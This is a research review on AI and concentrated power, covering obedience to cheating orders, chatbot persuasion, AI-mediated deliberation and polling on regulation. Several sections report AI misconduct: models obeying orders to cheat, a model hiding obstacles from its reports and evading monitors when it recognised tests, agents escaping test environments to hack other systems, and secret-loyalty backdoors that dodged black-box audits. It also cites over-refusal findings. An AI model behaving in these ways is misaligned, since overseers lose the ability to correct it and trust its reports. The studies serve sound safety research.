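Language models were more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as human agents, paid them more if they followed instructions, and gave the same instructions to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They used a die task and then a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, while the models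 obeyed about 95 per cent of the time in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

If an official needs three clerks to falsify a record, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of agreeing, the plan will succeed about 6 per cent of the time. If an AI system does all three jobs and has a 95 per cent chance of obeying each order, the plan will succeed at least 86 per cent of the time. This supports one step in the argument about AI and coups, that replacing people with machines can remove some of the refusals that would hinder a leader.

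These tasks are weak evidence about coups because nobody in them could lose more than a little money. The models also complied less often when the cheating looked like tax evasion, so they might refuse even more often if ordered to arrest a judge. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Warnings made the models cheat less. The most effective one, added at the end of the user's instructions, prohibited the model from misreporting the results under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness and integrity reduced cheating less. A company could use such warnings to stop junior staff from cheating, but they would offer little protection against a chief executive who could have them removed.

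Written instructions to an AI system may help investigators because, unlike a spoken hint to a colleague, they can leave a record. But the record is useful only if someone outside the chain of command can read it.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

Elites may also use AI to change what the public wants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Averaged across versions of the experiment, agreement rose by 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

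The models were most persuasive when they presented a lot of facts. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people feared would be AI's main advantage, added less than half a point.

The models also made more mistakes when they gave more facts. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things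 up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments during election campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results for more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

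These effects are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on people's votes at less than one percentage point. But the comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because viewers can ignore an advertisement, while these participants had agreed to a conversation. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that they also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

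Much of the effect fades. About a third of it remained after a month in Lin's experiments, and 36 to 42 per cent in a follow-up to the British ones. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

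The human persuaders in that research included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours each. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, while the fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

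AI's main advantage over the debaters was speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where neither side can deliver 300 words at once.

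### Persuasion in everyday use

An AI company that wanted to influence its users would have to do so while they were asking about recipes, homework and spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test whether this would work. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the eight-week experiment.

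One group kept using the ordinary chatbot. Another group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The last group also used the ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader three-question measure, the hidden persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

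The chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to encourage talk about the economy, 40 per cent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income. People who had more of these conversations didn't change their minds more, perhaps because a sentence or two in a conversation about something else is easy to overlook.

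The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the subject in the day before that survey, the effect of the hidden arguments was about three times their average effect, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

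Users in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more users. But moving even 1 per cent of voters from one side to the other would turn a 49.5 to 50.5 per cent defeat into a narrow victory. A company could also try methods this experiment did not test, such as changing the model's training or the sources it relies on.

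### Who gains from persuasive AI

A bigger training budget makes a model less of a persuader than one might expect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training specifically for persuasion made more difference, and fairly small groups could afford it. The researchers took a small, freely available model, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

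A campaign group with little money could therefore have a very persuasive chatbot, but it would lack an audience. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with the company's Claude chatbot were about elections or voting. A group that wants voters to spend ten minutes with its own chatbot has to find them and hold their attention, and a rich campaign can pay more for both.

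The companies that supply AI already have an audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that these companies could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. Independent researchers could detect some of this by repeatedly asking the models the same questions and checking whether the answers change. Ordinary users are less likely to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people were about as likely to think a persuader had lied to them whether a small or large share of its claims was inaccurate.

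Many groups can therefore get a persuasive AI, but few can reach a large audience with it. The effects also fade, so an elite that paid to shift opinion a year early, as in Kunievsky's model, might find that most of the shift had disappeared by the time it was needed. Repeated conversations might preserve it, but a company would have to keep reaching people who rarely ask about politics. None of these experiments had two chatbots compete for the same person's vote, so they don't show how much of the effect would survive in a campaign where both sides used AI.

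### Feeling in control of government

AI can also affect the public's position without changing anyone's political opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats the state's use of AI as a principal–agent problem and identifies three ways the principal could lose control.

Assessability is whether people can understand how the AI reaches its decisions. Dependency is whether the government could still take the work back from the AI, or has lost the staff and knowledge it would need. Contestability is whether people can challenge a decision and get it changed. A benefits office might do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could publish every rule its software follows but have nobody left who could do the work if the software failed.

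The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the UK through an online panel. Each read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions, human officials did the work, and in others, a fast and accurate AI system did it. Some of the AI descriptions included a paragraph about one of the three problems. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control of it.

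Trust was higher when the description mentioned only AI's benefits (3.71) than when it described human officials (3.21). The sense of lost control was also higher, at about 4.5 compared with 4.14. Adding any of the three problems raised the sense of lost control to around 5.4 and reduced trust to below the level for human officials. About two-thirds of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

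The wording probably contributed to these results. In one description, the tax authority was "at the mercy of the AI system", and in another, the result was a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The human officials were slow and made mistakes, but no description placed them in an unaccountable office or had them apply secret rules. The experiment therefore can't show whether people object to AI in particular or would dislike any office that nobody could understand, challenge or replace.

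It also measured how people felt, which can differ from how much control they have. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains hide later problems. A government could win trust by paying tax refunds faster while dismissing the people who know how to calculate them. If the public objected only after something went wrong, the government might no longer have the staff to change course.

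### Group statements written by AI

In the best-known hopeful experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers built a system called the Habermas Machine to help people with different views find common ground. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how the mediation system works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements (32, for instance), and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the statements that did best. Members rank these and criticise the winner, the system writes revised versions, and the members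 vote again. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was modest, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups also ended up less divided than they began.

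The method of counting predicted votes matters politically because it can change which statement wins. Suppose three of five people prefer statement A, the other two strongly object to it, and all five can accept statement B. In a ranked vote between the two, A wins three to two. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied member, B would win. The designers have to pick a rule, and participants may never learn that a different one would have produced a different statement.

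The Habermas Machine gave minority views roughly their proportional weight at first and somewhat more after participants' criticisms. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI to organise thousands of contributions but warns that ordinary AI summaries often underrepresent minority views.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. A group can benefit from understanding exactly why it disagrees, and a system that rewards broadly acceptable wording may hide the conflict. For example, landlords and tenants could both endorse "fair and affordable rents" and still disagree about what the rent should be.

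Later work has had mixed results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them. They said this was mainly because of inclusiveness, although participation was no more equal than before. The AI also steered the groups' discussions. People can therefore feel that a process has become fairer when it hasn't, which could help an organiser who wants to appear to consult people without giving up any influence.

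*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that people in one study were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If sceptics stay away, any statement the discussion produces will not represent the whole public, however carefully the system weighs the opinions it receives.

Researchers have begun to use these tools outside online panels. In April 2026, a team from Leeds held two meetings at a community centre in Ravensthorpe, in the north of England, one with an AI assistant and one without. The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) describes a plan to recruit 30 residents. With only one meeting of each kind, one talkative or well-informed resident could make as much difference as the AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long responses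 from residents about a land-use dispute. This is closer to real government, but without a similar dispute handled by human analysts for comparison, we can't tell whether the software helped officials understand residents better.

### From volunteers to institutions

The difference between human and machine obedience may be smaller in a ministry than it was in the online experiments by Köbis and colleagues. The human agents who refused to cheat in those experiments gave up a small payment from a stranger, while a civil servant who refuses an order may lose a career. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter in the room pressed people to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person, and 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. Robodebt also ran for years with the help of human staff.

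The difference could also be larger in a real office, where staff can warn one another, contact a journalist or refuse together. These experiments gave the human agents no way to do any of that. Institutions also choose whom they employ. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, people who saw how agents had reported past die rolls preferred to choose dishonest ones, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A manager who did this repeatedly could end up with a workforce much more compliant than the average model in the experiment.

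But after trying the die or tax task both by themselves and by delegating it, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves next time. Officials with 20,000 files to process can't easily do all the work themselves, and an employer may decide for them whether to delegate.

The deliberation experiments don't test whether officials act on what the public says. No government had promised to follow the statements that groups produced with the Habermas Machine. Legislators might ignore such statements, as most of them ignored Kalla and Porter's dashboard. To test this, a council could commission AI-assisted statements on 20 local disputes and promise in advance to hold a formal vote on ten of them, chosen at random. It could then compare how often it did what residents had asked in those ten disputes and in the other ten.

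## Tests of whether AI systems obey, and whom

Köbis and colleagues found obedience in language models, which adds to worries about concentrated power but eases worries about loss of control. A test of obedience therefore means little unless we know whose orders the system follows and who can change that.

### What it means to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also take some effort to achieve, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

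On this account, control requires four things. With a benefits office, for example, the minister must be able to decide what the office is for and change her mind later. The office must be able to see what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. It needs enough capacity to cope with disruptions, such as a sudden rise in claims. Its staff and software must pursue goals that fit the minister's.

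People can lose any of these without an AI gaining anything. If thousands of claimants used AI to write long appeals, the office might stop functioning even though every AI had done what its user asked. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI.

They also argue that control is always relative to a particular person or group, and to a particular level. A president whose army consists of obedient machines has more control than before, and the citizens have less. A company can lose control of one AI agent for an afternoon but keep control of its business. The definition is so broad that, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, people have long been losing control in this sense. The loss-of-control claim is much narrower, because it requires all humans, including the owners of AI, to lose control of where society is going.

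### Misbehaviour in late 2026

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

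OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, it failed more often than the older model to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This is the old problem of hidden information, since a manager can't correct a failure they don't know about. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding tool greatly reduce these omissions.

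*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors. This makes the other results harder to interpret. A model might misbehave in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real but only 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 6 per cent. If its successor behaves just as badly in real work but recognises nine-tenths of the tests, they will measure 2.8 per cent. Nobody has shown that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's better conduct, but researchers cannot rule it out from the scores alone.

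OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In September 2026, U.S. senators held a hearing on AI agent attacks. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

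People disagree about what such incidents mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its own incidents were a "consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A misconfigured test environment can explain how an agent reached other people's systems, but not why it attacked them. The agent might have treated them as part of the exercise, or pursued its task without regard to who owned them. Either possibility would worry the owners, who had no say in the test.

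These incidents fall well short of the loss-of-control claim, because the companies could still stop and replace the agents. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that after a wave of such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the companies lost control of particular agents but still controlled what they built next.

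### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a more systematic attempt to estimate the danger, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had previously called this risk "very low".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods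 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters because capabilities are changing quickly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 5 per cent chance that it could do serious damage covertly, and a 50 per cent chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. If these are independent, the risk is 0.25 per cent. If a more capable successor has a 50 per cent chance of being capable of such damage, the risk rises tenfold, to 2.5 per cent, even though alignment and monitoring are no worse. Anthropic itself says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

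The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the company gave METR staff wider access. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change during its checks. A longer investigation would still face the problem Cotra describes, that nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests.

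### Requests to help seize or abuse power

Researchers have run only a few tests of whether AI would refuse to help someone abuse their office. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers, such as mass surveillance and the targeting of critics, and gave them to five leading models in March 2026. Some requests were blunt, while others used euphemisms, developed over several messages, or asked for routine changes to existing software.

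Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always resisted blunt requests, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did. Grok 4 complied with half of these requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. But all five models almost always complied when asked to make a routine change to software plainly built for repression. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a fault in a database that scored citizens' behaviour.

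The software result may matter more for real governments, where officials usually receive small tasks, as the staff who worked on Robodebt did, rather than an order to build a dictatorship. Most of these tasks look much like ordinary administration. The purpose of Hall's software was clear, so the models had the information they needed to object. However, Hall used other AI models as judges and had not yet compared their scores with human ratings.

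Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. The improvement could mean that Claude has become harder to misuse, or that it has learned these particular scenarios. Free Systems calls for new scenarios that are kept secret until the models are tested on them. Other developers seem to have made different choices. *The Alignment Tax*, from Live in the Future, gives later scores for 20 models, with refusal rates ranging from 91 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

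Many ways of gaining power are legal, and it is less clear that an AI should refuse to help with these. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests that mentioned no illegal or harmful methods. For example, a user might want a promotion that would displace their boss, or a licence that a competitor holds. The study also included 192 requests that shifted no power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as requests for dark fiction.

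| What the user wanted | Share of requests the models refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something sensitive that shifted no power | 20.3% |

The models refused 41.3 per cent of requests to take power from a whole society, compared with 13.8 per cent of requests to take it from an individual. They still helped with most of the society-wide requests. The user's existing power made little difference. Across all the power-shifting requests, the models were slightly more likely to refuse users who were already dominant, but Martorell and colleagues couldn't detect this difference for power grabs alone.

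Average refusal rates also overstate the protection. The most cautious model refused about 35 per cent of the power-shifting requests and the least cautious about 1 per cent. A user who is refused can try another model, so the most compliant model that is good enough for the job matters most. Anyone can download DeepSeek V3.2 and run it privately, unaffected by any rules its developer later adopts.

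In PowerBench, the odds that a model would refuse to help a user take power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This bears on loss of control, because a misaligned AI might get less help from other AI systems than a person would, at least if it admitted what it was. The models answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many now use, and a preliminary check on eight models found that they refused less often when they reasoned.

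### Refusals that protect rulers

A refusal can also serve the people in power. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in where the activity took place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity took place in China than abroad or in an invented country. They were also more sensitive to whether a request would help people organise than to whether it criticised the government. Even a peaceful pro-government rally made refusal more likely.

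This pattern resembles earlier findings about Chinese censors, who often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. Developers in China must follow rules on political content, but they also use different training data and methods, so the experiments can't show that the rules caused the pattern.

Users in other countries can meet similar restrictions. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that models queried from Australia refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical material about five countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14 per cent for five countries that do not. A model that won't help write a leaflet against a dictator could score well for caution while weakening one of the public's few remaining checks on his power. Researchers testing whether refusals limit power therefore have to record whom each refusal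 protects.

### Hidden loyalties

Both Hall and PowerBench tested what a model does for an ordinary user. The coup argument also involves models that secretly serve one person, and those could pass such tests easily.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small models with a secret loyalty to one politician to test black-box audits. The models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit that politician, but only in narrow circumstances. In those circumstances, they did so in about 70 per cent of conversations, compared with at most 1 per cent for other politicians. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

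Auditors who could only converse with the models never found the loyalty unless they knew which politician it favoured. When they did know, each attempt succeeded between 0 and 17 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the technique. A patient auditor may still succeed at such low rates, since 30 independent attempts at 10 per cent each would have about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. Knowing whose name to ask about is harder. When the researchers mixed the loyal examples into about 30 times as much ordinary training data, auditors using these techniques found nothing even when they knew the name, although the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the relevant conversations.

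Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out the planted examples, though less precisely when they were rare. But an executive who planted a loyalty in his own company's model might also decide which data the auditors saw. Anthropic claims in its report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but an outsider would need to inspect the training process to check that.

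These models were much smaller than the leading systems, and their loyalty was cruder than the kind that could help with a coup. Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings may do better, since earlier researchers recovered some hidden objectives that way. But so far there is little reason to trust an audit that consists only of asking the model questions.

### Many agents with different users

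Even if every AI obeyed its own user, a group of users could still do badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The study ran five models through 77 scenarios in which people shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar or a group booking.

The single agent did better than separate agents in every setting. In the scenarios with a shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result when one agent served everyone, compared with 30 per cent when separate agents could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. As the teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, many agents never did anything. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

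GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back someone else's job without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results. A loyal agent can therefore harm another agent's user even when the group gains.

These results weaken the case for giving every citizen an AI representative, but they are not a good argument for a single AI that serves everyone. The single agent in the experiments had no political interests and no owner who could favour one user over another. In a society, whoever ran such an agent would decide whose requests came first. Common rules could achieve much the same without giving anyone that power. After Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents clearer instructions, the Opus 5 team booked patients successfully 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent without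 those instructions.

*Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), found that teams of agents doing software and consulting work acted less safely than single agents. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility: agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Governments that replace whole offices with agents could therefore keep the gaps in accountability that those offices had.

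### From a laboratory to a society

Passing tests can't prove that an AI system always follows its instructions, though a single clear failure can disprove it. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a system that handled a million tasks a day. Most of those failures might be trivial, but the tests wouldn't show whether any of them could bring down a government.

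For people to lose control of a whole society, AI systems would have to act against everyone's wishes, be capable enough for it to matter, get past safeguards, and do so in a way that people could not reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one of these steps does not automatically support the whole sequence. The hacking incidents provide small-scale evidence about the first three steps but almost none about the last, because the companies recovered.

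Laboratory tests are even less suited to detecting gradual disempowerment. The AI systems in a tax office could pass every test of obedience while the office lost the ability to work without them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep the authority and the practical means to reverse it. A government could test those practical means directly by switching off the AI systems in one office for a week and measuring how much work the staff could still do. If it repeated the test every year, a steady decline in the staff's output would give an early warning that no test of the AI systems themselves could provide.

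### Who decides when an AI refuses

A president who replaced his officials with an AI would still face some resistance if the AI refused unlawful orders, but somebody has to decide which orders are unlawful. Hall describes a confrontation between Anthropic and the American government in early 2026, when Amodei drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who ran the defence department, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's decisions.

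Hegseth's objection has some force, whatever his motives, because voters did not choose Amodei and can't remove him. Hall adds that an AI often lacks the context to judge a request. For example, an order to score citizens' engagement might be part of a plan for repression or of a harmless survey. A model that refused everything suspicious would be useless for much legitimate government work. Justin Cui and colleagues found in *OR-Bench* (2025) that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models.

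Hall presents the opposing argument that AI without good values will become a tool for anyone who wants to do harm. Complete obedience gives the decision to whoever owns the system or holds office at the time, so it is not neutral. Most people would want a civil servant to refuse a minister's corrupt order, even though her refusal also overrides an elected politician.

But each official has their own conscience, while copies of one model share the tendencies its training produced, including ones nobody chose. In PowerBench, both American and Chinese models refused slightly less often when asked to help reduce the power of the United States and its allies than when asked to help reduce that of China and its allies. The developers' nationality made no detectable difference, so the bias was probably not a deliberate policy on either side. The gap was under two percentage points, but millions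 of users could encounter the same bias.

The remedies for the two dangers also conflict. To guard against misaligned AI, people must be able to correct a model that behaves badly. But whoever can correct it can also train away its refusal to help with a coup. If nobody could change the refusal, the AI's decision would be final even when it was wrong. One possible solution is to split the power to change the refusal, so that a government would need the agreement of the developer and a court to remove it, and the developer could not remove it alone.

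It would also help if the rule came from law. Many armies already require soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, and a legislature could write a short list of orders that no government AI may carry out, such as cancelling an election or arresting judges. A company that built such an AI would be following the law instead of its own politics. A president who wanted to cancel an election would probably claim that an emergency allowed it, but the AI could decline to act until a court had ruled. Such a delay could be disastrous when an army is under attack, but cancelling an election is seldom so urgent that a court could not hear the case first.

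## Public opinion, lobbying and control of AI companies

A legislature can regulate AI only if enough of its members are willing. Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules, while AI companies spend heavily to influence the people who would write them. The way governments have regulated AI is therefore one place to look for the old gap between elites and the public.

### What people tell pollsters

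In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought it was too fast and 8 per cent too slow. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

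Changes in wording hardly affect the main result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports on a similar question asked in February, which let people answer "not sure". Although 16 per cent did, 63 per cent still answered "too quickly", and only 19 per cent answered "about the right pace". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 per cent said the pace was about right in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone chose a speed. People who are unsure therefore seem to favour "about right" when they have to choose. The difference between the parties is less certain. YouGov found that 66 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly, a much smaller gap than AP-NORC's.

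Wording matters more when pollsters ask how people feel about AI in general. In Pew's June survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited. But Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that when people could call AI's effect on society "mixed", most did, while 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most Americans are worried or that most are ambivalent. Still, negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Our World in Data compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

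Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, notes that concern has grown from 37 per cent in 2021 (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy should have the keys*). Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that almost all of this growth came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular. Concern has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, through three years of rapid progress in AI.

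Our World in Data also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People who are somewhat concerned may still think such a disaster is unlikely, so the figure does not measure how many Americans expect one.

Poll questions about regulation rarely include its possible drawbacks, though including drawbacks can change people's answers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. Kornbluh cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 80 per cent of Democratic voters and 61 per cent of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation of AI.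 Some of them might change their minds if told that stricter rules would delay new medicines or help China catch up.

The public also tends to distrust both the federal government and businesses on AI. A Fox News poll found that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In a Bentley–Gallup poll reported by Semafor, only 27 per cent of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

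None of these figures represents global opinion. In a 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

Officials sometimes have good reason to follow experts instead of the public, as they do with interest rates. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew compared the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. An official who opposes stricter rules therefore can't easily claim to be following expert opinion. However, Pew surveyed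 both groups in 2024, and experts may have changed their minds since.

### Where policy followed opinion

Several governments have moved in the direction poll respondents favour. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the one in Illinois. The Next Web explained the European Commission's new powers in August 2026.

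| Law | What it requires or allows | From |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
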